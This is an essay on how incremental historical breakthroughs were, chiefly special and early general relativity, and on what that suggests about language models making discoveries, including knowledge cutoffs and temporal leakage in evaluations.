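# How incremental were historical scientific breakthroughs, and what does that predict for AI discovery?

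## What it means for a breakthrough to be incremental

Historians call a scientific discovery incremental when it adds a step to what people already knew, and revolutionary when it overturns some of that knowledge. Relativity, quantum theory and evolution by natural selection usually count as revolutionary. People have long argued about whether they should, and the answer now matters for predicting what AI can discover. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from much of what people have written. If the great discoveries were new combinations of published results, a model trained on all those results might well find the next combination, but training on more text will not supply a decisive step that was never in print.

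The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised nearly all human knowledge, had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reprinted his question. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this suggested a cure.

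In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, explained the problem differently. Wolf had been a star pupil but, by his own account, became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. His main example of a breakthrough is Copernicus, who proposed that the earth orbits the sun. Copernicus did so against everything his contemporaries knew, or, in Wolf's words, "despite all his training dataset". Both men assumed in 2025 that language models had discovered nothing. Language models have since made discoveries, but their disagreement about where discoveries come from does not depend on that assumption.

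### Two pictures of how science grows

Wolf's talk of paradigm shifts goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which the historian Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists spend nearly all their time on what he called normal science. They accumulate results by solving puzzles with a shared paradigm, a body of assumptions, concepts, standards and model solutions that they absorbed as students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains the word "puzzle" by comparing a normal scientist to someone doing a crossword, since both expect an answer to exist and know roughly what it looks like.

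Occasionally a result does not fit the paradigm, and Kuhn calls it an anomaly. Scientists mostly ignore anomalies or explain them away. Kuhn does not blame them, since no theory fits everything and a field that dropped its theory at each misfit would have no theories. But some anomalies affect work that the field does every day, and if they persist long enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn calls a crisis. The crisis may pass, but if a rival wins the community over, the result is a paradigm shift. Scientists then replace the assumptions they share, along with the standards for what counts as a problem or a solution. They may even lose some explanations that the old theory provided. This is why Kuhn writes that a new theory "is seldom or never just an increment to what is already known".

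The opposing view has several origins. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem, whose work on medieval physics the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* lists at length, defended the continuity of science across the supposed breaks. Economists reached a similar view by studying invention. Joseph Schumpeter, as Songyuan Teng recounts, held that "new combinations" drive economic development. Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on the same idea, treating new ideas as reconfigurations of old ones. This process is called recombination, which means making something new by joining ingredients that already exist. Since each new idea can combine with all the others, candidates are never scarce, and Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* argues that the limit on growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

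The mathematician Henri Poincaré had observed long before that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but that the supply is infinite and most are of no interest whatever. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces the passage, in which he describes invention as "discernment, choice."

These pictures overlap. Kuhn describes the discoverer's last step as a new way of ordering data that are "now all assembled", and he borrows from another historian the phrase "handling the same bundle of data as before". One of his examples is close to pure recombination. John Dalton gave chemistry its atomic theory by bringing in questions and concepts from physics and meteorology. Kuhn counts this as revolutionary because chemists afterwards asked different questions and drew different conclusions from old data. Someone who sees breakthroughs as recombination could accept this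 account and still call Dalton's work a new combination.

Neither side has an account of how a person gets from the puzzle to the idea that would explain it, a step philosophers call abduction. Kuhn thought this step was inscrutable and might always remain so.

### Four questions inside one word

Two people who disagree about whether relativity was incremental may therefore be answering different questions. At least four need keeping apart.

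*Availability* is how many of a discovery's ingredients were in print before the discovery was made. An ingredient is any result, concept, mathematical tool or measurement that the discovery used. We can mostly measure availability by checking publication dates.

*Revision* is which accepted assumption the discoverer had to give up. It depends on whose assumptions we consider. Kuhn points out that astronomers could accept X-rays as one more piece of knowledge, while for physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes, X-rays violated the rules of their field.

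*Lead time* is how much later someone else would have made a discovery if its discoverer had not. Nobody can observe this directly, so the best evidence comes from cases where several people made the same discovery independently.

*Search effort* is how many wrong turns and how much labour it took to get from the ingredients to the result. Surviving notebooks and letters show it, but finished papers almost never do.

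A discovery can be incremental by one of these measures and far from incremental by another. The printing press combined screw presses, paper, ink and metal casting, which were all familiar in fifteenth-century Europe, so availability was close to its maximum. It also required almost no revision, since Johannes Gutenberg did not have to abandon any belief about the world to combine them. But the search took years. A lawsuit of 1439 already mentions a press and a secret venture, and his Bible appeared only around 1455.

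Alvin Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Darwin drew on Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics of scarcity for his theory of natural selection. The rest came from breeders. Most of the ingredients were therefore already in print, but the theory revised earlier beliefs as deeply as any in the history of science, because Darwin had to give up the idea that species are fixed. His lead over other scientists was probably still short, since Alfred Russel Wallace had the same theory by 1858.

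The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026) raises the question of why natural selection took until 1859, when every farmer since antiquity must have observed the essence of the idea. One plausible answer is that farmers didn't know the earth was immensely old, which was Lyell's contribution. Without that much time, selection could not turn one species into another. Even in 1859, Darwin had no account of how traits pass from parent to offspring, and the one he later proposed was wrong, as Djajadikerta recalls. The theory spread anyway. Evidently, a discovery can succeed without all its ingredients and is not guaranteed even when they are all available.

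### What hindsight does to a list of ingredients

Availability is the easiest of the four measures to get wrong, because historians list a breakthrough's ingredients when they already know what the breakthrough was.

Some arithmetic gives the scale of the problem. Suppose a field has a thousand live results and ideas at some date, and a discovery joins five of them. The number of ways to pick five things from a thousand is

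1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion.

Someone who looked at one set every second would need about 260,000 years to see them all. The list drawn up afterwards consists of one set. The other eight trillion have vanished, and with them most of the difficulty, so it looks as if the discoverer had five things on the table and only needed to push them together. (The numbers are made up, but a larger field or a longer list only makes things worse.)

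Scientists don't search through every combination. Poincaré made the same objection to his own picture of discovery, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2012). He wrote that sterile combinations never even occur to the inventor, as though someone had already examined the candidates and let only the promising ones through. This greatly reduces the number of combinations left to consider, but the preliminary examination is a large part of the discovery, and lists of ingredients omit it. It is also biased, because scientists learn which ideas are promising from the paradigm they trained in. That may be why Kuhn found that the people who invent new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to the field.

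The statistician William Farr mapped deaths from London's 1849 cholera outbreak and found that they fell steadily with height above the Thames. He believed that foul air gathered in low places and caused the disease. The real cause was the water, which was filthiest near the river. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak very well but would never have identified a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

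That objection seems right for a system trained only on Farr's tables. A language model is trained on much more than tables, though, and the physician John Snow had argued in print in 1849 that water carries cholera, so the model would have had the missing idea. But Snow's was one of a great many theories of cholera, and nothing marked it as the right one. The model would still have had to pick it out, so the objection survives in a different form.

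General virtues such as simplicity are not much help in picking out the right ideas either. Djajadikerta's example is J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons dotted through it. The model was simple, agreed with what physicists knew, and rested on a vivid analogy, but it was wrong. A list of the ingredients of modern atomic theory leaves out dozens of ideas that looked just as good at the time.

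In hindsight, people also misdescribe the earlier work that a breakthrough built on. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that a constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Kuhn objects that Galileo said no such thing. Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces, and his concepts gave him no way to ask the question Newton thought he had answered. Listing "Galileo's law of gravity" among the ingredients of Newton's mechanics therefore credits Galileo with part of Newton's work. Kuhn blames textbooks for much of this, since they are rewritten after every revolution to keep only what leads up to the present, but he thinks the temptation "to write history backward" is universal.

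The opposite error is also possible. Accounts that focus on one person tend to leave out the forerunners, which makes an ordinary next step look like a leap. Correcting either error takes the rather laborious work of recording what people at the time took seriously, in their own terms, including ideas that came to nothing.

### Why asking a model for relativity proves nothing

A machine could in principle avoid the historian's problem. Researchers could give it everything scientists had published by some date, including the dead ends, and see what it finds. This is difficult because of how language models learn.

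A language model begins as a huge collection of adjustable numbers with random values. In training, a computer gives it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The computer then adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of words. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, then facts, then something of how arguments go. After this stage, the model only continues text, a limitation that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) notes for models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions and works through problems.

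A model's training data contains nothing written after a date called its knowledge cutoff. Developers usually announce a cutoff, mainly so that users know when answers may be out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on the announced date for anything stricter. The true cutoff can be a few months later, and a developer's standing instructions to the model can include facts from after the cutoff.

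Any general-purpose model has been trained on Einstein's relativity papers and a century of textbooks, lectures and worked exercises about them. If it produces the theory on request, it may have derived it or recalled it, and the equations would look the same either way.

Researchers have tried telling models to ignore what they learned after a given date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, which gives the model a date on which its memory ends and tells it to assume that it never learned anything later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work. Nine models were given 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers.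 The other 276 or so had resolved after all the cutoffs. A model that could set its knowledge aside should do about equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between them.

Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were simply harder, using questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek was, if anything, slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen. Difficulty does not easily explain that gap, since both models answered the same questions, but this is only one pair of models.

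Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning samples, yet they still showed a larger gap than the other models. Checking a derivation of relativity for anachronisms would therefore not reveal whether the model was working towards an answer it already knew. The instruction also worked far better on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, than on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is the hardest to suppress. If they are right, relativity must be close to the worst case, because so much has been written about it.

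A modern language model brings present-day concepts to a historical problem, as well as knowledge of the answer. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, call such models "temporally overexposed" for this reason. A model that thinks of 1905 in terms of spacetime doesn't have to do the hardest part of the discovery, even if it never recites the theory. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a small model only on Victorian texts from 1800 to 1875, and when they asked it to explain a computer, it described a "hypertrophied lung". Telling a modern model to ignore later concepts is unlikely to make it as ignorant of them.

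Systems of this type are vintage language models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen historical date. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed stopping a model's knowledge at 1911 to see whether it finds general relativity. Later text is hard to keep out of the training data, and its presence there is usually called temporal leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces one case to library records. The filter used each source's primary date, so it could admit later volumes of periodicals that had started before 1913.

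## Historians on special relativity: what was in print by June 1905

Special relativity is the theory of space and time that Albert Einstein submitted to the journal *Annalen der Physik* on 30 June 1905. Its two principles are that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that light has the same speed for all of them. It follows that two people moving relative to each other disagree about lengths, how fast clocks run, and whether two distant events happened at the same time. Other physicists had already published nearly all the equations. Historians have argued since the 1950s about what, if anything, was missing from this earlier work.

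The equations came out of a problem with the ether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space and carried light waves. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism gave these waves a definite speed, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which physicists took to be their speed through the ether. The earth circles the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should be moving through the ether too. A sensitive enough experiment should have detected this motion, but experiments kept failing to do so.

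### The record up to June 1905

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley made the best-known attempt to detect the earth's motion through the ether in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and recombined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the ether was stationary, the round trip along the line of the earth's motion should have taken slightly longer than the one across it, and turning the apparatus should have moved the fringes. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, puts the expected shift at several tenths of a fringe, large enough to detect, but Michelson and Morley saw far less.

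George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 both proposed that an object moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. The shrinkage cancels the expected delay. At the earth's speed, it shortens the planet's diameter by about six centimetres. Lorentz reasoned that if the forces that hold a rod together change with motion in the same way as electrical forces, a moving rod settles at a shorter length (Darrigol, 2005, *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*).

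Lorentz also introduced a strange kind of time. He wanted to prove that motion through the ether has no effect on optical experiments, at least to a good approximation, and he found that Maxwell's equations keep their form in a moving system if one replaces the time t with

t' = t − vx/c²,

where x is the position along the line of motion. He called t' local time, because it varies from place to place. To Lorentz it was a mathematical aid, and t was still the real time. Woldemar Voigt had used the same expression in 1887 in a paper on light waves, which Lorentz had missed.

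| Date | Author | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Voigt | Formulas for light waves with a time that depends on position |
| 1887 | Michelson and Morley | No sign of the earth's motion through the ether |
| 1889, 1892 | FitzGerald, Lorentz | Moving bodies contract |
| 1895 | Lorentz | Full account of local time |
| 1898 | Poincaré | We have no direct intuition that distant events are simultaneous, so we need a rule |
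| 1900 | Poincaré | Clocks set by light signals show local time |
| 1900 | Joseph Larmor | Most of the later transformations, with a hint that moving processes slow down |
| 1904 | Lorentz | Transformations for any speed below that of light, with errors |
| November 1904 | Poincaré | The principle of relativity as a general principle of physics |
| 5 June 1905 | Poincaré | The corrected transformations, which form a group |

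In a lecture at Saint Louis in September 1904, Henri Poincaré stated the relativity principle, which says that physical laws are the same for an observer at rest and one moving uniformly. He also wondered whether physics would need a new mechanics in which nothing could travel faster than light. In his note of 5 June 1905, he corrected Lorentz's formulas for electric charge and named the transformations after Lorentz.

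Because the transformations form a group, two of them in succession amount to a single transformation of the same type. Poincaré had worked this out in a letter to Lorentz in May. If the two speeds are u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, the combined speed is (u + v)/(1 + uv). Two steps at half the speed of light give 0.8 of it, and no number of steps reaches the speed of light itself. Poincaré was ahead of Einstein mathematically, and in the long memoir that followed in 1906 he treated the transformations as rotations in a four-dimensional space.

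### From a clock error to time itself

Poincaré belonged to the Bureau des Longitudes, which set distant clocks by telegraph, so he had practical reasons to think about the problem. In 1900 he remarked, in passing and without proof, that Lorentz's local time is the time moving observers would read on their clocks if they set them by exchanging light signals. Darrigol supplies the proof, which needs only school algebra.

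Two clocks, A and B, are a distance L apart and move together through the ether at speed v, with B in front. Someone at A sends a flash to B, and someone at B immediately sends one back. Clock B is running away from the first flash, which gains on it at only c − v and so takes L/(c − v) to arrive. Clock A is running towards the returning flash, which takes L/(c + v). But the two people don't know that they are moving. They assume that light takes equally long each way, so they credit the outward trip with half the total. They are wrong by

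L/(c − v) − ½[L/(c − v) + L/(c + v)] = vL/(c² − v²) ≈ vL/c².

Since they think the flash arrived sooner than it did, they set clock B behind by this amount. A clock a distance x ahead of A therefore reads t − vx/c², which is Lorentz's local time. For clocks 3,000 kilometres apart, moving at the earth's speed, the error is about a millionth of a second. Checking the clocks with more light signals would not reveal the error, because every check would contain the same one.

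Poincaré always regarded the apparent time shown by clocks moving through the ether as an error. He thought that clocks at rest in the ether showed the true time, but that nobody could ever tell which clocks were at rest.

Einstein did without the ether. No set of clocks was then privileged, so he had no reason to call one reading true and another apparent. He used the signalling procedure to define what it means for distant clocks to agree. He then assumed the relativity principle and the constancy of the speed of light, and derived the transformations from them.

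A shorter derivation than his shows how little these assumptions leave open. Let a second observer pass the first at speed v at time zero. Ordinary intuition gives x' = x − vt for the position of an event as the second observer measures it. Allow an unknown factor γ, so that x' = γ(x − vt). By the relativity principle, the reverse relation must look the same apart from the direction of motion, so x = γ(x' + vt'). Now follow a flash of light that leaves as the observers pass. Both find that it travels at c, which means x = ct and x' = ct'. Putting these into the two relations gives

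ct' = γ(c − v)t and ct = γ(c + v)t'.

Multiplying them together and cancelling tt' leaves c² = γ²(c² − v²), so γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). With γ known, the relations between x and x' also fix the time of any event for the second observer:

t' = γ(t − vx/c²).

Einstein's derivation also produces Lorentz's term vx/c², but it assumes nothing about electricity, magnetism or the forces inside a rod, so the result applies to every clock and every process. Einstein concluded that a clock carried round a loop will be behind one that stayed put when it returns. According to Darrigol, Poincaré never discussed the slowing of clocks.

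Poincaré's and Einstein's theories make the same predictions for the electrodynamics of moving bodies, but Darrigol argues that the difference between them is more than verbal. He cites an argument that Poincaré used more than once. A moving observer sets off a flash, and after some true time the light has spread into a sphere. The observer's rulers have shrunk along the direction of motion, so they measure the sphere as an ellipsoid, longer in that direction. In Einstein's theory, every observer finds a sphere. Poincaré had combined one observer's time with another observer's lengths, which is reasonable only if one of the times is the real one.

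### How Einstein got there

Norton reports in *Einstein for Everyone* that, by Einstein's own reckoning, the discovery took seven years or more. Historians can follow only part of it because, as Norton complains in his chapter on the theory's origins, there are almost no primary sources from before 1905 apart from a few remarks in letters.

Those letters show Einstein changing his mind slowly. In 1899 he told Mileva Marić, his future wife, that he doubted whether anyone could attach a physical meaning to the ether's motion. In 1901 he was still planning an experiment to detect the motion of matter through the ether. He later stopped looking for that motion and adopted the relativity principle.

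One of Einstein's reasons was a familiar fact about magnets. If you push a magnet past a loop of wire, a current flows in the wire, and the same current flows if you push the wire past the magnet instead. Lorentz's theory explained the two cases differently. The moving magnet produced an electric field, while the moving wire met no electric field and a magnetic force acted on its charges. Darrigol notes that several physicists had already pointed out that the explanations differed, and that most of them accepted this, expecting finer experiments to reveal a difference between the cases. Einstein thought that a theory should not draw a distinction that corresponds to nothing in the world.

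Einstein's first attempt at a better theory failed. If there is no ether, the simplest way to satisfy the relativity principle is to assume that light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, like a bullet. Einstein tried this and found that light from an accelerating source could back up on itself, because successive waves travelled at different speeds. He gave the theory up and was stuck for a long time. He later recalled that the solution came in the spring of 1905, during a conversation with his friend Michele Besso, when he saw that he had to change the concept of time.

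Norton (2004) argues in *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics Prior to 1905* that the Michelson-Morley experiment, where textbooks often begin, played no memorable part in Einstein's path to special relativity. Einstein found two older results more compelling, the yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars and Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light in moving water. Norton suggests that these results mattered because they supported local time directly, almost independently of any theory of electricity. He credits Einstein with a stubborn determination to make electrodynamics obey the relativity principle and warns against reading "mystical prescience" into it.

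Thinking about the magnet could even have led to the new idea of time. In another piece, Norton uses a simple thought experiment to show that if some observers find an electric field near the magnet and others don't, they must also disagree about simultaneity. Nobody knows whether Einstein reasoned this way before 1905, and a discoverer may not have taken a route from evidence to theory just because it is neat.

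### Priority, borrowing and distance

Arguments about credit for relativity mix up three questions: who published first, whether Einstein used others' work without acknowledging it, and how far his paper went beyond what others had done. Only the third bears on whether the breakthrough was incremental, but disputes over the first two have produced useful evidence.

Edmund Whittaker started the dispute in 1953 with a history of ether theories that credited relativity to Poincaré and Lorentz. The historians Gerald Holton and Arthur Miller defended Einstein's originality. In 2024 Jean-Marc Ginoux sided with Poincaré in a book that he promised would end the controversy. Weinstein (2025) criticised the book at length in *Convergences and Divergences*, and Ginoux (2025) replied angrily, point by point.

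Ginoux has a strong case on priority. Poincaré published the same transformations more than three weeks before Einstein submitted his paper, and Lorentz wrote in 1921 that Poincaré had obtained the perfect invariance he himself had missed. Ginoux also seems right that Poincaré's letter of May 1905 contains the formula for combining speeds. Weinstein argues that the formula's symbols only label transformations, not the velocities of bodies. But Poincaré wrote that they were speeds, and a body at rest for the last observer moves at the combined speed for the first. Still, Poincaré gave the formula in a private letter and did not present it as a new law of motion.

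The case for borrowing is weaker. Ginoux finds it suspicious that Einstein cited earlier work seven times in his March paper on light and hardly at all in June. He adds that the June paper's title, "On the electrodynamics of moving bodies", repeats a phrase from Poincaré's Saint Louis lecture. But according to Darrigol, several papers with similar titles had just come out in German journals. Weinstein reports that Holton counted eight papers on the subject in the *Annalen* alone between 1902 and 1905. Holton also pointed out that Einstein did name Lorentz when referring to the theory of 1895.

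Ginoux's most technical argument concerns a step in Einstein's derivation where he replaced an undetermined factor a(v) with φ(v) = a(v)/√(1 − v²/c²) without explanation. Miller had remarked that Einstein seemed to know the right answer beforehand, and Ginoux takes the substitution as a sign that he did. Weinstein replies that Einstein carried the unknown factor almost to the end and used symmetry to show that it equals 1, which would be an odd way to copy a known result. Einstein also had reason to give φ(v) its own symbol, because in the provisional formulas it multiplies lengths at right angles to the motion, and he was about to argue that motion leaves those lengths unchanged.

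Giacomini (2026), in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*, used library registers, booksellers' advertisements and newspapers to trace where the lecture had reached, which bears on whether Einstein could have seen it. A Paris review printed it on 15 November 1904 and a mathematical journal in December. An English translation came out in Chicago in January 1905 and reached the university library at Göttingen by 10 February. Poincaré then included the lecture in his book *The Value of Science*, which Lausanne booksellers were advertising in May. Einstein's friend Maurice Solovine later recalled that their reading group in Bern had read the book, but his recollection does not establish when.

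Lorentz's 1904 results were also available to Einstein. A supplement to the *Annalen* carried a summary in 1905, and the university library in Bern received the supplement, as Giacomini notes. Einstein wrote reviews for it, so he was not cut off from the literature while working as a patent clerk. But Giacomini insists that "availability is not influence", and nobody has found a document showing that Einstein read either work in time.

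Poincaré's note of 5 June can't have given Einstein the idea for his paper, because Einstein had already described the paper in a letter to his friend Conrad Habicht, as a draft that modified the theory of space and time. Editors date the letter to 18 or 25 May, and Giacomini argues for 1 June.

If Einstein had read everything in print, he would have known about as much as Poincaré. Poincaré and Lorentz knew the ingredients better than anyone, because they had made most of them, but both kept the ether and its true time and did not take the step that Einstein took. This is the best evidence in this case that having the ingredients is not enough. Ginoux would answer that there was no further step to take. In his view the transformations are the theory, and he asks Weinstein what the mathematical difference is between Poincaré's version and Einstein's. There is none, but a physicist who believes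 in a true time will look for different things from one who doesn't, and Poincaré kept hoping for a deeper explanation of why all forces obey the same transformations.

Other physicists had some of the ideas Poincaré lacked. Darrigol finds that others had already proposed most of the components of Einstein's paper. Alfred Bucherer had rejected the ether and accepted the relativity principle. Emil Cohn had rejected the ether, given local time a physical meaning and alluded to the slowing of clocks, but he felt free to break the relativity principle. According to Darrigol, only Einstein reformed space and time, built a theory of motion on two postulates, and fully grasped what the transformations mean physically.

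Historians who study the setting in which Einstein and Poincaré worked tend to treat Einstein's step as smaller. Peter Galison, as Weinstein recounts, places Poincaré among telegraph engineers and Einstein in a patent office full of applications for synchronised clocks, so both men met the problem of coordinating time at a distance in their work. Richard Staley credits Poincaré with going further than any other physicist before 1905 in connecting the problems of electrodynamics to a criticism of the basic concepts of mechanics, although Giacomini notes that Staley thinks Einstein did not know Poincaré's Saint Louis lecture. These accounts explain well why both men were thinking about clocks and light signals in the same years, but not why only Einstein stopped believing in true time.

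### Was the theory overdue?

In February 1955, two months before he died, Einstein wrote to his biographer Carl Seelig that special relativity, seen in retrospect, had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Lorentz had found that the transformations were essential to Maxwell's equations, and Poincaré had gone deeper. Einstein said that he had known Lorentz's work of 1895 but not Lorentz's later papers or Poincaré's related ones. He thought his own contribution was to recognize that the transformations concern space and time in general, not only electricity and magnetism. Weinstein takes the letter largely at face value. Ginoux objects that the only evidence is Einstein's own testimony. That is a fair objection to his account of which papers he knew, but a weaker one to his claim that the theory was ripe for discovery, because there he was giving credit to others.

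The physicist Frederick Lindemann used to go much further. He said that scientists with their wits about them could have reached relativity by pure logic soon after Newton. de Lange and Raab (2026), in *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*, try to make good on this. They start from the same pair of relations as the derivation above, x' = γ(x − vt) and x = γ(x' + vt'), but without any assumption about light. Solving for the time gives

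t' = γ(t − vx/V²),

where V is some speed. They show that V must be the same for all observers, but logic alone can't fix its value. If V is infinite, time is the same for everyone and Newton was right.

To find V, they turn to Fizeau's experiment of 1851. Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is about 1.33. If the water flows at speed v in the same direction, the new rule for combining speeds predicts roughly

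c/n + v(1 − c²/n²V²).

Fizeau's result matches c/n + v(1 − 1/n²), where n is the refractive index of water and v is the water's speed, so the light picks up a little under half the speed of the water. The two expressions agree if V = c, and the Lorentz transformations follow.

The algebra is right and uses only techniques available by about 1800, but the argument is much less convincing as history. Fizeau's measurement came 164 years after Newton's *Principia*, and it did not puzzle people in a way that would have led them to question time. Augustin Fresnel had predicted the result decades earlier by supposing that moving matter partly drags the ether along, and Maxwell still doubted the experiment in 1867. No one had a reason to add the factor γ to a rule that worked well without it. Vladimir von Ignatowsky was the first to derive the transformations from the relativity principle alone,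 in 1910, when he already knew what the result should be.

de Lange and Raab accept the central difficulty. They find no indication that anyone in the two centuries after Newton ever asked the question their derivation answers, and they quote a remark that posing a problem is a finer art than solving it. Hindsight shortens the search here too, since a mathematician in 1750 would have had countless other assumptions to relax and no sign that this one mattered.

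Norton, in *history of special relativity*, argues that once Maxwell's electrodynamics was in place, little could stop something like special relativity from emerging. Before that, he says, no amount of thought about clocks and simultaneity could properly have led there. This fits the record better than Lindemann's remark does, because Maxwell's theory contained a fixed speed that clashed with the ordinary rule for adding velocities, and the clash gave physicists a reason to ask about clocks and simultaneity.

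### Scoring the case

Special relativity comes close to the maximum for availability, because the transformations, the relativity principle, the light-signal procedure and arguments for discarding the ether were all in print by June 1905. Poincaré had even written "There is no absolute time" in a 1902 book that Einstein read, but no published theory took the sentence literally.

Special relativity required a deep revision, mostly to the concept of time. Physicists could give up the ether without much difficulty, as Cohn and Bucherer had. According to Miller, whom de Lange and Raab quote, everyone found it acceptable that a moving body's dimensions change, but not that time is relative. A count of discarded assumptions would therefore be very low and would understate how hard it was to discard them.

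Poincaré published the transformations before Einstein did. Einstein's lead on the new account of time was probably years rather than decades, because many people were working on the problem and Cohn and Bucherer were close to solving it. This is a guess, since nobody is known to have reached the new account independently, and Poincaré had not adopted it when he died in 1912.

Physicists worked on the problem for eighteen years after Michelson and Morley's result. Einstein worked on it for at least seven, some of them on a theory of light that he had to abandon. He spent most of his effort finding out which belief was wrong. In a 1922 lecture, he recalled finishing the theory about five weeks after he realized that the mistaken belief was about time.

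## Historians on general relativity: eight years from the first idea to the equations

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in November 1915. In this theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path the curvature allows. The theory took him eight years. Historians know far more about those years than about the ones before 1905, because he published several versions he later gave up and left a notebook of private calculations.

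Newton's law of gravity had to be changed to fit special relativity. In Newton's law the sun pulls on the earth instantly, but in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant. Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, writes that any number of small modifications seemed able to reconcile the two.

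### From falling bodies to a variable speed of light

Einstein tried the small modifications in 1907, while writing a review of special relativity. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, quotes Einstein's later account that, in the theories he tried, a body moving sideways fell at a different rate from one dropped from rest. But physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

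Einstein therefore started from that fact. He assumed that no experiment can distinguish a laboratory at rest in a uniform gravitational field from one accelerating steadily through empty space. He later called this idea, the equivalence principle, the happiest thought of his life. It explains why all bodies fall alike, because in the accelerating laboratory nothing pulls on them and the floor accelerates toward them all at the same rate.

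The principle also let him work out the effects of gravity from the effects of acceleration. Suppose someone on the floor of the accelerating laboratory sends light to the ceiling, a height h above. The light takes about h/c to get there. If the acceleration is g, the ceiling has meanwhile gained a speed of gh/c, so the light arrives with its frequency lowered by a fraction gh/c². No wave crests disappear on the way, so a clock on the floor must run slower than one on the ceiling by the same fraction. By the equivalence principle, the same holds on earth. A clock one kilometre up gains about 3.4 millionths of a second a year on one at ground level.

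Light crossing the accelerating laboratory also appears to curve towards the floor, so gravity should bend light. In June 1911 Einstein submitted a paper pointing out that astronomers could test this during an eclipse, when stars are visible near the sun. He predicted that a ray grazing the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Johann von Soldner had published nearly the same figure in 1804, which he calculated by treating light as a stream of Newtonian particles.

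The equivalence principle was therefore in print well before the end of 1911, so a model with Hassabis's proposed cutoff would not have to invent it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) considers that step beyond language models.

In February 1912 Einstein submitted a full theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. The speed of light c varied from place to place and did the work of Newton's gravitational potential. His equation was

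∇²c = kcσ,

where σ is the density of matter, k is a constant, and ∇² is the same operator that links potential and matter in Newton's theory. Within a month he had found a mistake. If you fixed several masses to a rigid, weightless frame, the forces between them did not cancel, and the whole thing would start moving by itself. He repaired this with an extra term, which turned the equation into

∇²√c = ½k√c σ.

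The repaired equation no longer fit the accelerating laboratory, the case on which Einstein had built his theory. In such a laboratory c increases linearly with height, which the first equation allows in empty space, but the second equation requires √c to increase linearly instead. Under the second equation, the laboratory therefore no longer contained a proper gravitational field. Einstein wrote that he had made this change "with difficulty", and that the equivalence principle now seemed to hold only for infinitely small fields.

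Norton concludes from this that Einstein's famous principles suggested where to look, but when one of them clashed with the conservation of energy and momentum, he gave it up. Einstein chose between theories in large part by checking that they conserved energy and agreed with Newton's theory where Newton's works. Most accounts of the discovery leave out these rather dull requirements.

### The candidate that Einstein rejected

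Einstein became convinced that he needed a new geometry by thinking about rotation. A measuring rod laid along the edge of a spinning disc contracts, while one laid along the radius does not, so someone on the disc finds that the circumference divided by the diameter is not π.

Mathematicians describe such geometries with a metric, a set of numbers that converts differences in coordinates into real distances. On a flat sheet with square grid lines, the square of a distance is dx² + dy². On a curved surface, each term needs a coefficient that varies from place to place. In four dimensions the metric has ten independent coefficients, and in 1912 Einstein used them to represent the gravitational field in place of a single potential.

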